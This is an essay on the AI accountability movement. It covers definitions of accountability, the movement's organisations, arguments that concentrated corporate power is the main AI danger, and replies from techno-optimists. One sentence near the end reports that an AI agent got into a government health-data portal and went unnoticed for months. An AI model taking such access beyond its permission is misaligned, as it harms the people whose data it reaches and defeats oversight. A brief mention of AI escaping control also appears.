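# The AI accountability movement and its place in the debate over AI risk

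## What accountability means and who makes up the movement

The AI accountability movement is a loose alliance of researchers, campaigners, lawyers, journalists, trade unions and community groups. Its members want the companies that build artificial intelligence, and the employers, police forces and public agencies that use it, to answer to outsiders for what they do with it. Most of them think the main danger of AI is how a few powerful companies and their customers behave. This distinguishes them from techno-optimists, who think fast and lightly regulated development does far more good than harm, and from people whose main concern is existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI might kill or permanently disempower humanity.

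The AI accountability movement grew out of research on biased algorithms in the second half of the 2010s, mostly in the United States and Europe. It has no membership list, common programme or headquarters, and "movement" is partly a label used by observers. Many of the people it covers would rather say they work on algorithmic justice, civil rights, labour rights or technology policy.

### Accountability as a relation

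Politicians use "accountability" for almost anything good, from openness to value for money. Many researchers on AI use a narrower definition, which they take from Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union. Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. That gives five parts: actor, forum, duty to explain, judgement and consequence. (Bovens's own list has seven items, because he counts the forum's questions and a few other things separately.)

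Bovens had public bodies in mind, but his definition does not exclude private companies, because it does not require the forum to be the source of the actor's power. A minister answers to the parliament that delegated power to him. A software vendor has no such parliament, but it can still answer to a court, as do many people whom the court never appointed.

An invented case shows what is missing when accountability fails. A woman applies for a job as shift supervisor at a supermarket chain. The chain screens applicants with software rented from a vendor, which built it on a language model rented from a third company. Forty minutes later, she receives a rejection email. She suspects that the software marked her down for a two-year gap in her work history, when she was caring for her father.

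She does not know who the actor is, since the recruiter never saw her application and the vendor's name appears nowhere. Her only forum is the chain's own complaints address. Unless a law requires it, nobody has to give her reasons. No outsider has compared her score with other people's, so nobody can judge whether the software treated her fairly. Even if somebody found the penalty for the gap unfair, nobody would have to reconsider her application or change the software.

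Bovens distinguishes accountability from transparency and participation. If the vendor publishes sixty pages on how the software works, that is transparency. Bovens considers it a precondition of accountability but no substitute for it, because no particular body has to read the pages and act on them. If the vendor invites her to join a panel on the next version, Bovens classes that as participation, because people give their views before a decision is made, whereas accountability concerns conduct that has already happened.

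Scholars disagree about whether an actor must also face consequences. Bovens thinks so, but he requires only that consequences be possible. He deliberately chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" because an ombudsman often cannot punish anyone and still gets people redress. Bad publicity can also count, and the consequence may come from a body other than the one that asked the questions. Ellen Goodman took the same view when she brought a project on AI accountability to the NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications and information policy. In the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Accountability Policy with Ellen P. Goodman*, an interview about the project, she complains that people use "accountability" to mean transparency or the explainability of a model, and insists that it occurs only where choices have consequences, including good ones.

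### Four barriers

In her 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described how computers erode accountability and named four barriers to it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, applies those barriers to machine learning and combines them with Bovens's definition of accountability. For Nissenbaum, people are accountable when they step forward to answer for harm they are to blame for, and they are to blame when they caused the harm and were at fault in doing so. She feared that in a computerised society nobody would step forward, sometimes because nobody knew who was to blame and sometimes because the people who knew chose to keep quiet.

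"Many hands" is her name for harm that has too many contributors, which makes the first part of the relation, the actor, hard to identify. The supermarket chain chose the software, the vendor set up the ranking, the model company trained the model, and contractors may have labelled the data. Each can blame the next. Bovens knows the problem from government and lists four ways round it: hold the whole organisation to account, hold its head to account, hold any member to account for all the rest, or judge each person by their own contribution. Courts and regulators often pick the organisation, because then they don't have to find the guilty individual. This works less well for the supermarket applicant, because the contributors belong to several organisations with contracts between them. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and Garcez, 2026) proposes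 following responsibility down the supply chain, as far as the infrastructure. It would also make end users accountable, because language models behave unpredictably once they are in use. The proposal is reasonable, but it increases the number of parties who share responsibility.

Blaming bugs prevents judgement. If the vendor can call the penalty for career gaps a bug, and everyone agrees that software always has bugs, the harm seems unavoidable and the forum has no fault to find. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible than it was in 1996, because the model may well have learned the pattern from the chain's past hiring without any programmer writing a rule about career gaps. Cooper and colleagues put some hope in research on robustness, which tests whether a model behaves as expected in unusual or hostile conditions. Such testing requires developers to write down rigorously what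 they expect of the model, and a forum can then hold them to what they wrote.

Blaming the computer breaks the duty to explain. When the recruiter tells the applicant that "the system" did not select her, the statement is true but gives her no reasons. Software cannot justify itself, and the people who could justify the decision are not part of the conversation. This barrier could also be classed under the actor, since Cooper and colleagues stress that it hides the people who ought to answer behind something that is not a moral agent.

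The last barrier, ownership without liability, shields the vendor from consequences. The vendor owns the software and earns money from it, but uses its terms of service to disclaim responsibility for what the software does.

None of Nissenbaum's four barriers concerns the forum, because she assumes that somebody is there to ask for an account. The movement's complaint goes further than hers, since people in the applicant's position often have no body to turn to that could make all three companies answer. Cooper and colleagues include those who were harmed in the forum, but also allow for lawyers, advocacy groups, journalists and officials who act for them. The movement's organisations have taken on roughly this role.

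### From biased algorithms to corporate power

In 2016 and the years just after, people typically worried about biased systems. The best-known cases came from ProPublica's *Machine Bias* investigation of a risk score used in US courts and the *Gender Shades* study of face-analysis software. People first thought of technical or procedural remedies, such as better data, measures of fairness and outside testing. A yearly computer-science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, now known as FAccT, began in 2018 as an academic venue for this work.

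Some researchers were already studying more than individual AI systems. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017 to study AI's effects on society, and the institute soon wrote as much about AI companies as about their algorithms.

Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020 did more than any other event to turn attention to the companies. Gebru co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI and had co-written a paper on the risks of ever-larger language models, which Google wanted her to withdraw or take her name off. She says Google fired her. Google said she had offered to resign unless it met certain conditions, and that it had accepted her resignation. Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, follow her version and call the affair a signal moment. In either version, Google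 was the actor in Bovens's terms, and the people examining its work were its own employees, so it had a large say in how long the examination would last. A year later Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to do such research outside the big companies.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 changed the conditions for all this work. In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) recall that in 2023 academics and civil-society groups found they had to present their work as a contribution to AI, or as a criticism of it, to get grants. The companies also changed their position on regulation. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI developers. This surprised critics who had demanded regulation for years, and many suspected that the leading companies wanted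 rules that they could afford to follow but newcomers could not.

By then AI Now had put power at the centre of its work. AI Now's *Publications* presents its output as themes that lead to one challenge, "confronting tech power". The full title of the institute's *A Roadmap for Action* calls for making AI a fight about power, not progress.

But the older worry continued alongside the newer one. The entries under the ACLU's *News & Commentary about Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* include pieces on discrimination in hiring tests and on an algorithm that threatened families in a Pennsylvania county. One from October 2025 is about police who handcuffed a young Black man after an AI system mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. The same list includes an August 2025 article on whether giant companies will always have a monopoly on the best models.

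### Who belongs, and what each group does

Bovens distinguishes five kinds of forum: voters and parliaments; courts; auditors and inspectors; professional bodies; and interest groups, charities and other stakeholders. He has doubts about the last kind because such groups often cannot pass authoritative judgement or impose consequences. Most organisations in the AI accountability movement are of this kind. They can uncover and publicise facts, but they need somebody with more power to act on them.

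Three institutes in the United States do much of the movement's research. AI Now, which began at a university and is now independent, concentrates on policy. It testifies before Congress and comments on government rules, and its subjects include competition, labour, climate and biometrics. DAIR does research together with the communities and workers whom AI systems affect. Data & Society, which danah boyd founded in New York, studies how people and institutions use data and automation. Its researchers have helped to work out what an impact assessment (a written analysis of whom a system may harm, and how) must contain to count as accountability.

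AlgorithmWatch, based in Berlin, investigates automated decision-making in Europe and campaigns on European law. The Algorithmic Justice League, founded by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, combines research on face recognition with public campaigning and art.

The legal groups have easier access to forums that can enforce their decisions. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) brings lawsuits and lobbies legislatures. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of US civil-rights organisations, launched a Center for Civil Rights and Technology in September 2023. Hendrix (2026), in the Tech Policy Press *Newsletter*, describes its work as advocacy, education and research on AI and privacy, industry accountability and broadband access.

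The movement also includes journalists who investigate AI full time. The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* introduces nine of them, from five continents, who began ten months of work on the AI supply chain in September 2026 with up to $25,000 each. The announcement accuses Big Tech of capturing the media through grants and of pushing "inevitability and extinction narratives". This view of talk about human extinction is fairly typical of the movement.

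Unlike all of these groups, a union can penalize an employer directly, by striking or refusing to sign a contract, without waiting for a court or a regulator. If the supermarket's staff had a contract clause on hiring software, their union could at least ask management how the software works and file a grievance over the answer. But the union might owe nothing to a job applicant, because she is not yet on staff.

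People from other fields keep joining the movement under the same name. Karen Kornbluh, a former US ambassador to the OECD who later ran the National AI Office in the White House, started a newsletter called *AI Accountability Project* in November 2026. In her launch post, *Democracy should have the keys*, Kornbluh (2026) frames the question as who holds power in an AI economy and to whom they answer. She objects to what she calls tech exceptionalism, as when Uber said it employed no drivers and Airbnb said it was not a hotel, which helped each avoid existing rules. The vendor in the supermarket case could similarly say that it sells software and recruits nobody. Kornbluh comes from economic policy and has no background in algorithmic fairness, and her newsletter had hundreds of subscribers weeks after its launch, so it is better evidence that the term has spread than that the movement has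 grown stronger.

AI Now, which clearly belongs at the core of the movement, is wary of the word "accountability". In its *Featured Research Areas*, the institute warns that an emerging "AI Accountability template" may entrench the industry's power and undercut structural solutions, meaning measures that change who owns or controls something. Yet in the same list the institute also writes of fostering a "movement ecosystem" around AI in the public interest. The idea of a movement therefore comes at least partly from within, even if outsiders supplied the word "accountability".

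### Reform or refusal

AI Now's warning points to the deepest disagreement inside the alliance. Reformers want to make AI systems fairer and their owners answerable, and they accept that many of the systems will stay. Others would rather refuse outright some systems, or much of what the industry is building. Face recognition is the standard example. A version that works equally well on every skin colour is still a tool for tracking people, and those who lean towards refusal expect a good audit result to do little except help the police buy it.

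Vertesi and colleagues supply much of the groundwork for refusal, though they do not quite argue for it. They describe five "decoys", topics of debate that seem to challenge the AI industry but strengthen it: what AI really is, whether it is inevitable, whom it will disrupt, how to make it safe and how to regulate it. They also argue that when designers consult the communities a system will affect, they draw more people into building it without changing who makes the large decisions about money and resources. On this view, making a single algorithm fair matters little while a small elite builds up the infrastructure everyone else will depend on. Ruha Benjamin, a Princeton scholar of race and technology, made a similar argument at the Leadership Conference's convention in May 2026. Hendrix reports that she traced the problem to a corrupt ideology of power and saw a handful of discriminatory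 technologies as a lesser matter.

The decoy argument is weak because almost any engagement with AI, even hostile criticism, can count as help to the industry, and it is hard to see what evidence would show that a particular audit or law was not a decoy. Vertesi and colleagues concede that biased algorithms do real and reprehensible harm, and they say they do not mean to belittle the people who work on them. But the measures they name, such as higher taxes on capital gains and stronger antitrust enforcement, would not help the supermarket applicant for some years at least. The reformers' tools might get her an explanation this year, but would leave the three companies as powerful as before.

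Bovens's definition clarifies the quarrel a little. He treats accountability as one form of control among several, and the others don't require anyone to explain themselves. Banning a product and breaking up a company are both control in this wider sense. So the wing of the movement that wants to refuse or dismantle AI is asking for something that is not, strictly speaking, accountability. That may be partly why AI Now distrusts the term.

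### Three camps, or many views

Writers often divide the debate over AI into three camps. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, call theirs doomsayers, reformers and warriors. The doomsayers fear extinction and talk about safety. The reformers, who correspond roughly to the accountability movement, talk about ethics or integrity and point to harms that are happening now. The warriors talk about national security and competition with China, some because they believe the danger is real and others for financial gain. Schneier and Sanders say they share the reformers' concerns, so they are not neutral observers.

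Another version of the picture, common in online discussion of AI risk since 2023, replaces the warriors with boosters, or techno-optimists. Schneier and Sanders don't put boosters in a separate group, and they quote the investor Reid Hoffman's call to accelerate the technology in their passage on the warriors. The version with boosters helps explain debates that otherwise confuse an audience. At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against them, but for very different reasons. LeCun expected engineers to solve the technical problems and the technology to bring great benefits, while Mitchell thought job losses and disinformation were more worth worrying about. The two would probably have been on different sides if the debate had been about how strictly to regulate AI companies.

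*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) objects to sorting people into camps at all. It criticises the division between "Ethics" and "Alignment", but most of its reasons also apply to a division into three. People disagree about whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether there is a global race, whether freely available models are dangerous, and whether companies profit from talk of extinction. Someone's answer to one of these questions does not settle their answers to the others. The paper mentions accelerationists, security professionals, open-source developers and people in poorer countries as groups for whom neither label was made. It also argues that sorting people does harm, because it hardens stereotypes and leads people who partly agree with the other side to keep quiet about it. The debate was heated enough in 2024 that the paper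 withholds some of its references to protect individuals.

Bristow and colleagues trace one of the root disagreements to how likely people think it is that AI systems will escape human control. One group sees this as a real prospect, and the other thinks the chance is negligible. The researchers also point to a difference in values, between protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, and first helping those who are worst off today. The three camps are therefore reasonable labels for positions, but they are less reliable as labels for people. Schneier and Sanders list Bengio among the doomsayers, yet he has repeatedly warned about the concentration of power in a few companies and governments, a complaint he shares with the accountability movement.

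## The argument that concentrated corporate power is the main danger

The complaint about concentrated power, which Bengio shares, is the accountability movement's main argument. Its members seldom set it out formally, but it has roughly four steps:

1. A few companies control the AI stack, meaning the chips, data centres and cloud services, data, models and applications that AI depends on.
2. That control lets them and their customers decide where to use AI, and on whom.
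3. The people on the receiving end usually cannot leave or object.
4. Those people therefore bear the costs, while the owners keep most of the gains.

Even if all four steps hold, they show only that concentrated corporate power is a serious danger. Calling it the main danger would require comparing it with others, including the extinction that some AI researchers fear. Writers in the movement seldom make that comparison, because most regard talk of extinction as a distraction.

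### Evidence from AI Now and Karen Hao

The AI Now Institute published a long statement of the argument, *Artificial Power*, in June 2025. In it, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argue that the largest technology companies profit however the AI market turns out. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out the computing power that AI developers need. If computing power stays scarce, they gain by controlling the supply. If it becomes cheap, they can build AI at lower cost into the search engines, office software and online shops that people already use.

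Brennan and colleagues collect cases from the past decade or so to show that people cannot object. Michigan spent $47 million on software to detect benefit fraud and accused more than 60,000 residents based on its output. Seventy percent of the determinations were wrong. Landlords have rejected tenants because of background reports full of errors, and the tenants often never learned why. In New York City, an official chatbot told a resident that an employer could legally fire someone for filing a sexual-harassment complaint. When the city asked what data had gone into the chatbot, Microsoft replied that this was proprietary.

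One of their cases, about a tool that predicted which hospital patients would develop sepsis, had a better outcome. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the tool from Epic, the leading maker of electronic medical records. Epic advertised it as 80 percent accurate, but University of Michigan researchers later measured its accuracy at 63 percent. Epic disputed the finding, then overhauled the tool after a medical news outlet investigated it. Outsiders with access to data had a say in what happened, though the patients never did.

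These cases are good evidence that people often cannot object, but weaker evidence that a concentrated AI industry is the cause. Michigan bought its system years before the boom in large models. A claimant there could not have taken her claim to a rival state agency, and having twenty competing vendors of fraud software would not have helped her. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that small, little-known vendors sell much of the AI used in workplaces and government. They also raise the objection that such vendors no more serve the largest AI companies than a small business serves the power company by using electricity. They answer that cloud companies make it hard for customers to leave. If a consultancy such as Deloitte already runs its government work on Google's cloud, it will find it easiest to add Google's AI model too. This is a plausible forecast of the market's direction, but it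 does not explain what happened in Michigan.

Brennan and colleagues argue that the public is helping to pay for data centres. Indiana exempts data centres from sales tax on electricity for up to fifty years, while residents pay 7 percent. A 1,000-megawatt data centre would have an annual electricity bill of $492.6 million, so the exemption would cost the state about $34 million a year, or $1.7 billion over fifty years. Brennan and colleagues also blame data centres for a 37 percent rise in household electricity bills in Georgia within two years. That example is less convincing, because customers there were also paying for two new nuclear reactors.

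The journalist Karen Hao makes a broader version of the argument in *Empire of AI* (2025), a book about OpenAI based on some 300 interviews. She told Hendrix (2025), in *Decolonizing the Future*, that she sees each large AI company as an empire. In her view, it takes other people's data, labour, land and water, claims to do so for everyone's benefit, and insists that it must keep growing because a worse empire would otherwise win.

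In the book, Hao writes about Mophat Okinyi, a Kenyan who worked for Sama, a contractor OpenAI hired to help build a filter for toxic text. His quota was 15,000 pieces of sexual content a month. He and his colleagues had to read each text closely enough to classify it, including texts that OpenAI had prompted its own models to write. Hao says the work paid about $2 an hour and broke the people who did it. Okinyi's wife left him and took his stepdaughter. Hao also went to Chile, where Google wanted to cool a data centre with water from one of the country's few public sources during a historic drought. Residents campaigned for years to get the attention of Google's headquarters, which then sent representatives who spoke English but no Spanish.

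Hao's first-hand reporting gives a much better idea than any market statistic of how hard it can be to object, but it fits awkwardly with a theory about concentration. She blames much of the damage on a race that OpenAI set off by presenting itself as the good alternative to Google and enlarging its models as fast as it could. If rivalry drives companies to take more water and labour, breaking them up might make things worse. Her complaint is more about how large and politically powerful each company is than about how few of them there are.

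### Measuring concentration

Economists can at least measure how concentrated the AI stack is, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of all the companies in a market. A market of four companies with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent scores 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among a hundred companies scores 100. US antitrust agencies, which use the index to screen mergers, consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

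Concentration in AI chips is far above that line. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), a short trade-press summary, puts Nvidia's share of the computing power in AI chips at over 60 percent, with Google and Amazon making up most of the rest. Nvidia alone contributes at least 3,600 to the index. The share is an estimate, but the index would stay above 1,800 unless that estimate were almost twenty points too high. Companies that want to buy chips outright have had even less choice than the share suggests, because Google designed its chips mainly for its own data centres. However, TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports that Google now earns significant revenue by selling them to other operators.

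Cloud services look different. The shares below are estimates for July to September 2026 by Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm, as reported in ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026).

| Provider | Share of world market (%) | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26 | 676 |
| Microsoft | 19 | 361 |
| Google | 16 | 256 |
| Alibaba and Oracle | 4 each | 32 |
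| SpaceX/xAI | 3 | 9 |
| CoreWeave and Anthropic | 2 each | 8 |
| All others | 24 together | about 50 at most |
| Total | 100 | about 1,340 to 1,390 |

The total is well below 1,800 and seems to be falling. A year earlier, the three largest companies had 29, 20 and 13 percent of the market, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Those shares contributed 1,410 to the index, compared with 1,293 from the top three in 2026.

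AI Now could fairly reply that this is the wrong market, since AI accounts for only about a third of it. Ownership of the chips may matter more. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the industry, estimates that the share of the world's AI computing power owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, so ownership was becoming more concentrated. If the five companies owned equal parts of that 71 percent, they would contribute about 1,010 to the index. The real figure is higher, because Epoch AI finds that Google owns more than any of the others, but the combined share isn't enough to determine whether it passes 1,800.

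### Rivalry among model makers

Critics of the argument have a stronger case when it comes to the models themselves. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have overtaken one another repeatedly since 2023, and the price of a given level of performance has dropped steeply. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have tended to follow the best closed ones within months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released one that was comparable to o1, a model OpenAI had first shown four months earlier, and reportedly needed far less computing power to train it. DeepSeek may have depended on OpenAI, since many people believe it trained the model partly on o1's output, but a company that can lose its lead in a few months still has little control.

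Brennan and colleagues report a growing consensus that models are becoming a commodity, but they do not think this weakens their case. Model makers can compete fiercely while only a few companies supply the chips, data centres and routes to customers. When news of DeepSeek reached the stock market, Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17 percent, but those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. Investors apparently expected cheap models to help companies that already had customers to sell them to. These price changes are what one would expect if the argument is right, but one day of trading is weak evidence.

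The index also leaves out the financial ties between the companies. It counts Anthropic and CoreWeave as independent competitors in the cloud market, although Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave. CoreWeave's 2025 stock-market filing showed heavy debts and almost total dependence on large customers such as Microsoft. In 2023, the big technology companies supplied two-thirds of the money invested in generative-AI start-ups. In mid-2025, Microsoft was entitled to 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue, and outside programmers could use OpenAI's models only through Microsoft's cloud.

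Market shares understate how much influence the largest companies have. Still, an investment gives a company income and bargaining power, but not control. Brennan and colleagues describe Microsoft and OpenAI as dependent on each other. At the time, Microsoft could in effect block OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, and OpenAI's board could trigger a clause that cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most advanced technology. The claim that a few companies control the AI stack is true of chips. For the rest of the stack, it is more accurate to say that a small group of companies compete with and finance each other, and are hard to avoid.

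### How blame goes missing

People often cannot object to a decision because they cannot find anyone who made it. Dan Davies, a British economist and writer, calls an arrangement that causes this an "accountability sink". In his 2024 book *The Unaccountability Machine* he gives the example of airline staff at a departure gate, who have to enforce a policy they did not write and cannot change. The passenger gets angry at the staff, and whoever wrote the policy never hears about it. The sink protects the decision-maker from blame and also cuts off information that might have led to a better decision.

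Software makes an effective accountability sink because people can do what Nissenbaum called blaming the computer. At the supermarket chain, the recruiter can blame the system, and the manager who set the cut-off score never reads the applicant's complaint. Accountability sinks can also be useful, since rules that staff cannot bend protect people from favouritism. But someone with the power to change the rules has to find out when they go wrong.

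Describing AI as an agent can have a similar effect. An executive who announces that AI will eliminate jobs leaves out the employer who decides on the layoffs. Vertesi and colleagues argue that companies in many industries use the arrival of AI as a cover for ordinary restructuring, which they would otherwise have to defend on its merits. Yet calling a system an agent does not have to excuse its owner, just as a dog's owner can be held liable for a bite even though the dog acted on its own.

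Calling a technology inevitable can remove blame from an entire industry. The claim is usually made about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. If AGI is coming whatever anyone does, nobody chose it and nobody has to justify it. Brennan and colleagues say that this gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the systems already in use. Vertesi and colleagues add that the prediction can survive any number of missed dates, because the companies can always move the date. They compare it to religious expectation of a second coming, which can hold believers together partly because its details are so vague. Belief in inevitability also makes a risky investment seem necessary and a local defeat, such as a blocked data centre, seem like a mere delay.

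The critics are right that companies often draw a bad inference when they call the AI race inevitable. One company may be unable to stop the race by dropping out, but a government can bind every company in its territory at once. However, a prediction can be true even if it is convenient for the people who make it. Companies face pressure from their rivals whether or not anyone calls the race inevitable.

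### The five decoys

Vertesi and colleagues count inevitability among five "decoys", debates that they say divert critics from the growing network of money, infrastructure and political connections behind AI. Nobody has to plan this diversion, and well-meaning opponents of the industry set up some of the decoys themselves.

Arguments about what AI really is are the "ontological" decoy. Companies benefit from the vagueness of the term "AI" because they can attach it to almost any product to raise money or enter a new industry. A critic who objects that a product is "not really AI" is still talking about the product rather than the money. The warning against debating definitions is fair for academics, but legislators can't follow it, because a law on hiring software has to define hiring software, and vendors will look for gaps in the definition.

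The "disruption" decoy is the debate about how many jobs AI will destroy or change. Vertesi and colleagues don't deny that AI disrupts work, but they think the greater disruption is that companies are moving work to places where regulators can't see it, while a small elite gathers the chips, data and data centres. They also note that companies that praise disruption dislike being disrupted, and they accuse American firms of trying to shut DeepSeek out. This is the least convincing of the five decoys, because how many people lose their jobs, and who gains from it, is surely part of any account of economic power.

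Critics in the accountability movement consider "safety" a decoy because the word can mean reliability, freedom from bias or the prevention of human extinction, and companies use whichever meaning suits the audience. These critics object most to the conclusion that AI companies are the right people to deal with the danger the companies warn about. They say the leaders of those companies will suffer least from AI's other effects.

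Their main example of decoy regulation is Altman's 2023 request for a licensing agency, which they compare to railway owners helping to write laws that kept newcomers out. They also object that the EU's AI Act in many cases leaves companies to assess the risks of their own systems. They prefer the EU's Digital Markets Act, which labels certain companies and their main products "gatekeepers" and regulates how those companies deal with other businesses. They distrust rules about products and would rather use competition law to regulate companies' market power.

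### Testing the charge against accountability work

The paper's boldest claim is that some accountability work helps the industry. Vertesi and colleagues wrote the paper for the FAccT conference, and told its members that they were being drawn into the AI project when they studied biased algorithms or made systems more transparent. They give examples and a theory of how this happens, but they don't test the claim. They also argue that power in a network shifts when someone tries to hold it in place, so when regulators act on one part, the rest reorganizes where they can't see it. This makes the claim even harder to refute, because any victory over a company could mean that its power has moved elsewhere.

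Researchers could test this argument by splitting it into two claims and saying in advance what would count against each. The first claim is that audits and fairness work make AI easier to sell. Researchers could check whether police forces that have seen a favourable audit are more likely to buy face recognition than similar forces that have seen no audit. The second claim is that work on algorithms takes attention away from ownership and money. If so, foundations, campaigners and legislators who take up audits should afterwards do less on antitrust and tax. If they do more, work on algorithms leads people towards the larger questions. AI Now's history suggests that it can, but that is only one organisation.

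The companies' behaviour also provides some evidence against the idea that disclosure rules mostly help the industry, since companies should welcome rules that help them. In January 2025, Virginia lawmakers proposed several bills on the oversight, transparency and costs of data centres. According to Brennan and colleagues, the big technology companies fought the bills hard, and a political committee linked to their lobby group gave state lawmakers more than $100,000. Only one bill passed, which merely allowed assessments of data centres' effects on water and farming, and the governor vetoed it. Some of the bills would have directly cost the companies money, so they may not have minded the disclosure itself, but on the whole they did not act as if outside scrutiny helped them.

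### Benefits and voluntary exchange

Many critics of the movement reject the picture of AI as extraction. People who use a chatbot have mostly chosen to, can stop whenever they like, and presumably get more out of it than they pay, which is often nothing. Economists call the difference between what something is worth to a buyer and what the buyer pays "consumer surplus". The four-step argument leaves out this surplus, so it cannot show that the owners keep most of the gains.

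The market has also grown in a way that *Artificial Power* did not foresee. Brennan and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that AI had "little market demand" and that no profitable use was on the horizon. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on cloud services had reached $167.7 billion, 55 percent more than a year earlier, and TelecomTV reports that AI services made up about a third of the market. These figures measure revenue, not profit, and some of the money comes from AI developers spending their investors' funds, including funds from the cloud companies themselves. Still, it is now hard to argue that few customers want the technology.

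Brennan and colleagues accept that AI has improved cancer screening and can help find new uses for existing drugs, though they stress that the most successful medical tools did not come from chatbots or require such enormous companies. But they list AI's failures without showing how often it fails. To judge whether tenant-screening software makes renters worse off, we would need to know how often its reports are right and how fairly landlords treated applicants before using it.

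The argument from voluntary exchange is harder to apply to workers like Okinyi. A defender of the industry would say that nobody forced him to take the job and that he may have had worse alternatives. But consent is a much weaker defence if recruits don't know in advance what they will have to read and what it may do to them.

It is harder still to apply to people who are neither customers nor employees. Landlords choose to buy screening reports, and Michigan chose to buy its fraud detector, but the tenants and claimants had no say in either purchase. Brennan and colleagues write that AI is mostly used "on us, not by us". They give no figures, and so many people now use chatbots that the claim is probably false as a count of uses. It may well be true of decisions about housing and public benefits, where a mistake can leave someone without a home or income.

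## The dispute with techno-optimists and the industry's campaign against regulation

Techno-optimists reply that slow progress also harms people who have no say in it. They argue that a patient may die of a disease that better AI would have helped cure, and never know it or be able to complain. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and he called deaths that a blocked AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

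Much of Andreessen's manifesto consists of sentences that begin "We believe", and he offers little evidence for them. But economists, trade groups and think tanks have made more careful versions of the same case. They claim that delay causes avoidable deaths and slows growth, that markets correct errors faster than legislators do, that rules protect incumbents, and that American restraint lets China take the lead.

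### Lives, growth and errors

Driverless cars are probably the best evidence that delaying a technology can lead to deaths. Researchers at Waymo, a sister company of Google, reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles its cars had about 80 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had in the same cities. The researchers had an interest in the result, but if it is even roughly right, people will be injured unnecessarily in a city that keeps such cars out for five years.

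Accountability advocates can use the same example. California requires permits for driverless cars, and in October 2023 it suspended the permits of Cruise, a Waymo rival, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along the road. Waymo kept operating. The safety comparison also relied on crash reports that the federal government requires companies to file. So the techno-optimists are right that keeping out a product with a large, measured benefit does harm, but the case doesn't show that permits and reporting cause much delay. For most AI products, nobody has made a comparable measurement.

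On growth, Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators in the United States kept only about 2 percent of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001, while the rest went to everyone else, mostly through lower prices. If AI follows that pattern, the movement is wrong to say that the owners keep most of the gains. But Nordhaus's figure is an average over the whole economy, and AI may not follow it because the industry depends so heavily on one chip maker. The average also doesn't show who is harmed by mistakes.

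The claim that markets correct errors is strong when the person who suffers the error is the customer. Someone who gets bad answers from a chatbot can switch to another the same afternoon, and no regulator works that fast. The claim is much weaker for people who, like Michigan's benefit claimants, never chose the product and so cannot switch to another. Les Leopold, a labour writer, describes one such case in an opinion piece for Common Dreams. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health-data portal in June 2026, OpenAI noticed in August, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September.

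Many techno-optimists would leave AI harms to the courts, letting companies release products freely and pay for the damage afterwards. This is a respectable position, but it requires that victims be able to sue, and some of the industry's allies in Congress want to limit that. The AI Now Institute's *Reject Federal Sandbox and Civil Immunity Bills* names the RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill that would protect AI developers from some civil suits, and argues that such bills amount to a moratorium on state regulation.

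### Incumbents and China

The argument that regulation favors incumbents rests on the fact that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A rule that a company with ten thousand employees can meet by hiring a compliance department may force a company with ten to give up a product. Alliance for the Future, a techno-optimist advocacy group, warns in *Congress Should Set One AI Standard Before It Is Too Late* that start-ups may be unable to afford the legal work of following different laws in many states, and that only the largest companies may survive.

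Evidence from Europe's data-protection law, the GDPR, provides some support for this argument. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after the law took effect in 2018, websites cut the number of outside technology vendors they used by about 15 percent. They tended to drop the small ones, so concentration among vendors rose by 17 percent. This should worry the accountability movement, since its main complaint is concentration.

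Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting small companies. The heaviest duties in a 2026 Utah bill, HB 286, applied only to developers that had at least $500 million in annual revenue and had trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A start-up that pays to use another company's model would not meet those thresholds. The techno-optimists' argument is stronger against rules on the use of AI, in hiring for example, because those rules also apply to small businesses.

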